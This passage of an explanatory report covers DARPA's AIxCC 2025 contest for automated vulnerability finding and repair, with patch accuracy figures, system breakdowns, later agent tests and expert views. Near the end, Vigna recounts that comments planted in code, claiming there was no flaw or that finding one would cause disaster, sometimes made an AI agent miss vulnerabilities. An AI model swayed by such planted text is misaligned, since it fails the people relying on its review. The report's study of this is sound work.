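For repair, the researchers tested two simple agents, MultiRetrieval and Claude Code. MultiRetrieval is a single patching agent taken from Atlantis, and Claude Code is Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, which ran the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They gave both agents a proof of each flaw, so neither had to find the flaws first.

MultiRetrieval correctly repaired 31 of the 63 flaws, and Claude Code repaired 33. Both also produced many patches that passed every automatic test but experts judged wrong. The table compares them with the five finalists that submitted more than a handful of patches.

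| System | Patches judged | Correct | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRetrieval | 57 | 31 | 46% |
| Claude Code | 53 | 33 | 38% |
| Atlantis | 37 | 31 | 16% |
| Buttercup | 24 | 19 | 21% |
| Artiphishell | 11 | 11 | 0% |
| RoboDuck | 63 | 20 | 68% |
| FuzzingBrain | 60 | 14 | 77% |

A common mistake was to stop the crash without repairing its cause. In two of the challenges, a shared function left behind a "dangling pointer", the address of memory that the program had already released. Agents patched the code that called the function instead of the function itself, where the repair belonged. The proof no longer caused a crash, but any other code that called the function could still run into the same problem.

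The more accurate finalists took precautions such as testing a patch against several proofs, fuzzing the patched program or having an LLM review the change. But these precautions probably helped less than the table suggests. The simple agents attempted all 63 flaws, while the finalists could submit only the patches they trusted. The finalists also had access to newer models than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, including Claude Opus 4.

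RoboDuck and FuzzingBrain submitted most of their bad patches in bursts on one or two challenges, probably because they generated patches in parallel without properly checking for duplicates. Both systems also allowed patches for flaws they had not proved. This was risky, but Team Atlanta credits RoboDuck with three correct patches made without a proof.

Both simple agents used LLMs, so the experiment can't show how well a 2025 system would have repaired source code without one. The contest can't show this either, because all seven finalists used LLMs to write their patches. The experiment does show that a fairly ordinary agent could do much of the repair work. Together, the two simple agents repaired 36 flaws, including nine that no finalist repaired, while the finalists repaired 16 that neither agent could.

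LLMs were less impressive at judging the organisers' 13 reports of supposed flaws. BugBuster and Artiphishell, which relied mainly on an LLM's verdict, got ten and nine right. A system that accepted every report would have got eight right, because eight were genuine.

### Breakdowns

According to *SoK*, reliability explains most of the difference between the finalists' scores. The organisers released the challenges in seven phases. Buttercup did well at first but scored little after the third phase, and RoboDuck's performance declined after the fourth. Wireshark, which has 47 harnesses, probably triggered both declines. In one challenge, each compiled harness took up about 21 gigabytes, or around a terabyte in total, enough to fill the disks of a system that didn't manage its storage carefully. Lacrosse failed even earlier, when its central scheduler ran out of memory. The teams chose which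 logs to send to the organisers, so the explanations for Buttercup and RoboDuck are informed guesses.

Atlantis also failed on every challenge based on POI, a Java library for Microsoft Office files, while still reporting that it was running. A few hours before the deadline, Team Atlanta had found another bug. Atlantis was supposed to avoid patching the harnesses, which it recognised by looking for "fuzz" in the names of files and folders. In the last test, the organisers had put "ossfuzz" in the name of every project. With this bug, Atlantis wouldn't have patched anything if the final had used the same names, but the names in the final didn't contain the word.

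The team had built several bug-finding systems that shared as little as possible, so that one could fail without stopping the others. BugBuster's team also put stability ahead of new ideas, after software build errors had made it lose whole challenges in the semifinal. Even so, BugBuster's main fuzzers stopped halfway through the first trial round because their collection of inputs had grown too large.

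Because of smaller oversights, the finalists missed flaws that ordinary fuzzing could find. One flaw in systemd crashed the program only the second time it processed the input. Some systems tried the input once and discarded it, although the organisers ran each proof 100 times. Another flaw, in the video decoder dav1d, was detectable only with a particular sanitizer, and only Buttercup handled it correctly.

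Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system that applied their simple methods reliably would have finished in the top three. This doesn't show that a team could have done as well without LLMs, because those methods include the two LLM patching agents, and a patch earned three times as many points as a proof. Reliability mattered more in 2025 than in 2016, when Mayhem could break down and still win because idle machines earned points.

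### Newer agents on the same flaws

Team Atlanta repeated the patching test with newer models in early 2026. *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) reports tests of ten combinations of four coding agents and five models on the same 63 flaws. Each combination received the proof and the crash report, and had three attempts to produce a patch that passed the automatic tests. The team then reviewed all 630 patches by hand.

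The best combinations of agent and model repaired about 45 flaws and the weakest about 36, compared with 33 for Claude Code in the earlier test. A single general-purpose agent could therefore repair about as many of the flaws as all seven finalists had together (43), although the finalists also had to find them. The choice of model mattered more than the choice of agent. The team ran each combination only once, so small differences between them may be due to chance.

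Even with the best combinations, about 20% of the patches that passed the tests were wrong. With the weakest, about 40% were. The most common fault was a patch that removed the flaw but changed something else the program was supposed to do. Team Atlanta also asked an LLM to pick the best of several agents' patches for the same flaw. This usually matched or beat the best single agent, and choosing among three patches worked about as well as choosing among ten.

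For bug finding, *FuzzingBrain V2* (2026), which describes the successor to one of the finalists, comes closest to an experiment that removes part of a system, though it removes the fuzzing rather than the LLM. The full system found 36 of 40 flaws, apparently the same 40 C flaws as in the final. Without its background fuzzer, it found 35 but took longer. Without the tools for analysing the running program, it found 28, and its count among the 12 hardest flaws fell from nine to one. An LLM-based system could by then do without most of its fuzzing, but it still needed to check suspected flaws on the running program. But the developers had competed in the final, so they may have designed the new system with these flaws in mind.

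No study seems to have run recent models on the programs from the 2016 contest, which would allow a direct comparison of the two generations. *CyberBinGym* (2026) comes closest, because it gives current agents only binaries, as in 2016, though from real software. Across 100 tasks, OpenAI's Codex triggered the intended flaw in 88%, Claude in 85% and Kimi, a Chinese model, in 64%. Unlike the CGC machines, these agents received both the flawed and the repaired version of each program, so they could compare the two to locate the flaw.

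Turning those crashes into working exploits was much harder. The agents' success rates were 64 to 79 percentage points lower than for causing crashes, and none produced a working exploit in more than 24% of the tasks. Mechanical Phish had also struggled with this step, which the 2025 finalists never had to attempt.

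## What DARPA officials, veterans of 2016 and sceptics say

DARPA officials presented the 2025 results as a turning point. The Record's *DARPA announces $4 million winner of AI code review competition* (2025) quotes Andrew Carney, who ran AIxCC, as saying at the announcement that the competition had "fundamentally changed our understanding of what is possible", especially in repairing flaws. Kathleen Fisher, director of DARPA's Information Innovation Office, used almost the same words in DARPA's podcast *AIxCC* (2025), released the following month.

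### The officials' evidence

Both officials pointed to experts who had changed their minds. DARPA quoted Carney as saying people in the field had "moved from AI skeptics to advocates and adopters". Fisher said competitors had expected traditional program analysis to win.

Taesoo Kim, who led Team Atlanta, describes such a change on *What's in the SOSS?* (2026), a podcast from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). At the start, his team tested every LLM service it could find and judged them all unusable, so it decided not to use LLMs and to show how powerful the older techniques were. One of its tests replaced names in a program with meaningless words, to see whether a model could work out what the code did or only recognise it. The early models failed. Around the time of the semifinal in August 2024, newer models could follow the renamed code, even in programs the team had written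 so that no model could have seen them in training.

Kim's account supports Carney, since Kim's team had good reason to prefer the methods it already knew. But it also suggests that the main change happened outside the contest. The models improved within about a year, and DARPA gave the experts a reason to test them again. Kim also kept the older methods, telling The Record that "giving up on traditional tools is not the way to go".

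Fisher also said the machines took 45 minutes on average to find and patch a vulnerability. DARPA's written summary gives 45 minutes as the average time teams took to submit patches, which is a weaker claim because many of the submitted patches were wrong.

Carney called the results "the new floor" and told developers they had no excuse not to use this kind of automation. This has held up well as a forecast of what AI could do. By early 2026 a single coding agent, given proofs of the flaws, could repair about as many as all seven finalists had together. But in August 2025 most developers could not have run the winning system, Atlantis. Kim said that it depended heavily on the contest's cloud setup, and that most people, including his own lab, lacked the resources to run it that way. His team had to rework it for ordinary computers. Trail of Bits, however, had a laptop version of Buttercup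 ready when the contest ended.

### What DARPA said in 2016, and what followed

DARPA had also announced a revolution after the first contest. In DARPA's *"Mayhem" Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016), Mike Walker, who ran the CGC, said it had given "clear proof of principle that machine-speed, scalable cyber defense is indeed possible". He compared it to the Wright brothers' first flight, which didn't go very far but started a chain of events that changed the world. He was confident that it would help end attackers' built-in advantage sooner.

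"Proof of principle" fairly described machines that had exploited 20 of 82 small programs. DARPA's official programme page, *CGC*, lists the larger benefits the agency expected, including expert-level analysis and repair of software "at machine speeds on enterprise scales". Nine years later, Carney was still describing automated repair as the gap that AIxCC had to fill.

DARPA also hoped to create a lasting research community, and it succeeded. Shellphish and Trail of Bits entered both contests. David Brumley, whose company built Mayhem, advised on the scoring of AIxCC, according to *def con 33*, a copy of the event's programme. Trail of Bits noted with admiration that Lacrosse entered an updated version of a CRS that was almost ten years old. Lacrosse's system broke down early in the final, so its last place is poor evidence that the old design was obsolete.

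Mayhem, the 2016 winner, became a commercial product. CyberScoop reports that ForAllSecure renamed itself Mayhem Security and that Bugcrowd, a company that organises freelance hackers to test software, later bought it. SecurityBrief UK lists defence, aerospace, financial technology and gaming among the sectors it serves. It now also trains AI agents to find and fix flaws, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Bugcrowd Acquires Mayhem Security to Launch AI-Powered, Human-in-the-Loop Cybersecurity Platform*. Bugcrowd sells Mayhem as a tool for use alongside human hackers, which is some way from the autonomous defence that Walker had in mind.

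### What the veterans say

Tyler Nighswander competed in both contests, on the team that won in 2016 with Mayhem and on Theori's team in 2025. In DARPA's podcast he called AIxCC "a massive change and a massive shift in what I think is possible". He was most surprised that RoboDuck found real security bugs that the software's maintainers did not know about.

That alone was not new, since according to Brumley, Mayhem had already found thousands of unknown bugs in Debian's programs. The stronger case for a shift is that RoboDuck worked on the source code of large projects and could also write repairs. Nighswander has a commercial interest too, since Theori now sells Xint, a successor to RoboDuck.

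Trail of Bits sounded as confident in 2015 as in 2025. Its first CRS found vulnerabilities in 65 of the 131 programs in the CGC's qualifying round and patched 94. The company wrote in *How We Fared in the Cyber Grand Challenge* (2015) that this proved "without a doubt" that a machine could do the work of a talented software auditor. It added that its patching method would work on real software. Ten years later, Michael Brown, who led its AIxCC team, said in DARPA's podcast that AI had long promised to help defenders work at scale and that "today that promise was finally delivered on".

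The 2015 entry shows why the company could make the claim twice. That system inserted checks on memory access throughout each program, without needing to know where the flaw was. Of the 94 patched programs, 30 lost some of their functions and eight stopped working. DARPA also found that the patches increased processor time by a median of 76%. Trail of Bits finished ninth and missed the final. Buttercup had fewer accepted patches in 2025, with 19, but each one repaired a particular fault in real source code and passed a human review, so Brown's claim has much better evidence behind it than the earlier one.

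Giovanni Vigna, who founded Shellphish, is more measured. Before the 2025 final he said that Artiphishell showed "how much AI has changed the way we attack difficult problems", according to UC Santa Barbara's *Shellphish Submits ARTIPHISHELL to the Final Round* (2025). The abstract of his November 2025 lecture on the two contests, Politecnico di Milano's *Autonomous Vulnerability Analysis, Triaging, and Repair* (2025), says that writing harnesses and producing effective patches still take substantial work from human experts. The AIxCC organisers had supplied the harnesses, so the contest did not show that machines could manage without being given them.

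In a 2026 interview on the Silver Bullet Security Podcast, Vigna said that automation had "largely addressed" the problem of scale. He expects AI systems to compete with each other over memory errors while people concentrate on logic bugs, where a program works as written but the idea behind it is unsafe. He also said that an Anthropic agent working without human help won the undergraduate competition in a student hacking contest he runs. But when the organisers added comments claiming that the code had no vulnerability, or that finding one would cause a disaster, the AI sometimes missed the flaw.

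Brumley makes a similar point about intent in an interview with Pandagle in *AI Runs Fast But Humans Steer*. His example is a shop that lets a customer send a present as a web link. If someone posts the link publicly, anyone can claim the present. The code works as written, so a tool can't detect the problem without information about what the shop intended. Neither contest tested this ability, because both counted only flaws that a machine could prove with an exploit or a crash.

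In that interview Brumley said the lesson of 2016 was "Don't break stuff", but he did not compare the two contests. He said Mayhem won because it could check its own work, while rivals fielded broken patches. His explanation fits Mechanical Phish's trouble with its patches, though the scoring rule also helped Mayhem. The same lesson applied in 2025, when wrong submissions kept RoboDuck from second place.

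Shellphish does not seem to have published a post-mortem of its 2025 entry like its long Phrack article on 2016. CTF Radiooo's *Shellphish's final AIxCC Submission with clasm and honululu* (2025), co-hosted by Yan Shoshitaishvili, who helped build Mechanical Phish, discusses Artiphishell's design but came out before the results.

Wil Gibbs, who co-led the 2025 team, told ASU News in *PhD student goes from 'hackademic' to funded founder with cybersecurity solutions* (2026) that "the problem, almost, is that the AI is too exciting." He warned that LLMs can look right when they are wrong, and that people who don't check will notice only when something fails. Gibbs now runs a start-up, also called Artiphishell, that has raised about $1.5 million. It tries to trigger each warning that a company's existing tools produce and writes a patch for those it can trigger, but it does not look for new bugs.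 In a test on 1,000 warnings, it reproduced about 50.

This could save engineers a lot of time, but a warning may be genuine even if the system cannot reproduce the flaw. In the AIxCC final, the finalists together missed nine of the 63 planted flaws.

### What the sceptics say

One sceptical view is that the 2025 systems were mostly fuzzers with some help from LLMs. FuzzingBrain, a finalist, makes this charge against its rivals on its website, where it contrasts its own "LLM-first approach" with other teams that "relied heavily on traditional fuzzing". It also describes its 100,000 LLM requests in the final as unprecedented. But Buttercup, which relied on standard fuzzers, made about six times as many, so the number of requests is evidently a poor guide to how much a system depends on its models.

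The charge is partly right, since fuzzing alone could find just over half of the planted flaws. Trail of Bits chose its mixed design on purpose, and a slide from its *DEFCON AIxCC Stage Talk* reads, "Don't expect LLMs to do things they aren't good at!" But the charge does not apply to RoboDuck, which used fuzzing only as a backup, or to FuzzingBrain's successor, which did almost as well without its background fuzzer.

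The word "help" can also understate the LLMs' role. Kim gives the example of a web server that compares the hashes of two pieces of text instead of the text itself. A hash is a scrambled summary that is very hard to reverse, so symbolic execution gets stuck there. An LLM can recognise the hash function and replace it, for the analysis, with one that returns its input unchanged. The older technique still does the solving, but it needs the LLM to remove the hash first.

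Another objection is that the contest made the systems look more capable than they were. Trail of Bits warned in *Our thoughts on AIxCC's competition format* (2024) that if DARPA reused old, publicly documented vulnerabilities, LLMs could recall the answers from their training data. Systems that scored highly would then "likely struggle when used outside the competition". The organisers addressed much of this concern by writing most of the vulnerabilities themselves.

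The teams did have to change their systems afterwards. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the systems needed to handle a wider range of inputs than the contest's tidy format allowed, and to write reports that people could read. Trail of Bits built an entirely new system for medical devices, whose software often comes only as binaries. Trent Brunson, its research director, considers binaries a problem that AI has yet to solve. Kim is more optimistic and says that LLMs now reconstruct source code from binaries better than the standard tools. The 2016 machines worked on binaries, but the 2025 contest supplied source code throughout, so its results can't settle this disagreement.

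The remaining doubt is whether maintainers gain much. Justin Cappos, a New York University professor who helped develop the AIxCC format, said that AI tools had done better than expected on complex vulnerabilities. But he called many AI-generated bug reports "a lot of junk", according to NYU Tandon's *Claude Code Security Shows Promise, Not Perfection*. He was talking about AI reports in general, and the finalists' proofs should have protected maintainers from the worst of them.

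The real bugs from the final provide a better test. Woeste writes in *Hack to the Future* that the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund, where she works, had specialists check 27 possible flaws before anyone reported them. They reproduced all 27, so none was an LLM's invention, but some did not matter for security. The documentation for POI, the Java library for Office files, warns users to expect any kind of error when they open a document, so an input that merely causes an error does not count as a vulnerability there. Maintainers had already fixed some of the other flaws, and OSS-Fuzz had already found one. Reproducible crashes earned points in the contest, but they were not always worth a maintainer's time.

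### The 2025 systems since the contest

Later results answer some of these doubts. DARPA set aside $1.4 million for finalists that used their systems on important real software. Each team could earn up to $10,000 per project. By the time the scheme ended in March 2026, the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Linux, Android and the database SQLite. DARPA paid out $830,000, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

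Woeste gives figures for individual teams. FuzzingBrain's system found 62 vulnerabilities in 26 projects, and maintainers have confirmed 43 and patched 36. Team Atlanta found 25 in 16 projects, and maintainers have fixed nine of these vulnerabilities and confirmed eight more. BugBuster's team found 12 in the Linux kernel and related components, and ten elsewhere. These counts may overlap with DARPA's 83, so they cannot be added to it. They show that the systems could find flaws nobody had planted, and that maintainers judged most of FuzzingBrain's and Team Atlanta's reports to be correct.

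Companies have been slower to adopt the systems themselves. Kim, who also works with Samsung, says the company began using Atlantis on its own projects soon after the contest. Four of his doctoral students are starting a business to check smart contracts, the programs that control money on blockchains. Operators of critical infrastructure, whom DARPA most wanted to reach, have mostly not adopted the systems. Nighswander told Cybersecurity Dive that Theori had agreements with "fewer than five" of them. Some did not understand how the tools would work in their environment, some thought their own staff were enough, and others could not get permission. The main success is a project in which Trail of Bits and the US health department look for flaws in medical devices. Brown says it has led to many fixes.

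### Mythos Preview and Glasswing

Some people think the larger leap came after the contest. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model. Anthropic called it "a watershed moment for security" and launched Project Glasswing, which gave major software makers early access to the model so they could fix their products. The Verge's *Attack of the killer script kiddies* describes the announcement as a "security earthquake" and AIxCC as coming before it.

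Mythos Preview found 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox alone, according to Beauceron Security's *Claude Mythos signals a new era in AI-driven security* (2026), more than three times what the AIxCC teams found in seven months of paid work. By May, Anthropic was reporting more than 23,000 potential vulnerabilities across thousands of open-source projects, according to SecurityWeek. These were potential vulnerabilities, whereas DARPA counted flaws that the teams had found and worked through with maintainers. It is also unclear how much Anthropic spent, so the totals reflect the scale of the effort as well as the strength of the model.

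David Shipley of Beauceron Security, a cybersecurity company, played down the Firefox result, arguing that a skilled human could have found all 271 flaws. That may be true, but nobody had found them before, and both DARPA contests were about doing skilled work at a speed and scale that people can't match.

Nighswander was also unimpressed. "It's very cool," he told Cybersecurity Dive, but "this is the world that we've been living in for a while now". Brunson said companies might spend $50,000 or $75,000 on Claude without realising it, and argued that the contest's open-source systems were much cheaper. The contest's spending figures only partly support him. Buttercup spent about $39,600 in the final and Atlantis about $103,300, though each searched dozens of challenges for that money.

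The AIxCC systems also use commercial LLMs, so the two kinds of system are not really alternatives, and a better model should improve both. Theori intended this when it gave LLMs every part of the job. Vigna compares the present situation to "designing cars around an engine that doubles its power every six months". If he is right, much of the specialised software that the finalists built around the models of 2025 may soon be unnecessary, although their methods for checking results should remain useful.

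Finding flaws on this scale leaves maintainers with a lot to fix. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, fixed all 271 of its flaws within weeks, but it has paid engineers, while volunteers maintain many of the projects that Carney wanted AIxCC to protect. Even a correct patch has to be reviewed, merged and released in a new version. The organisers judged both contests, so neither measured how quickly maintainers could deal with what the machines produced.
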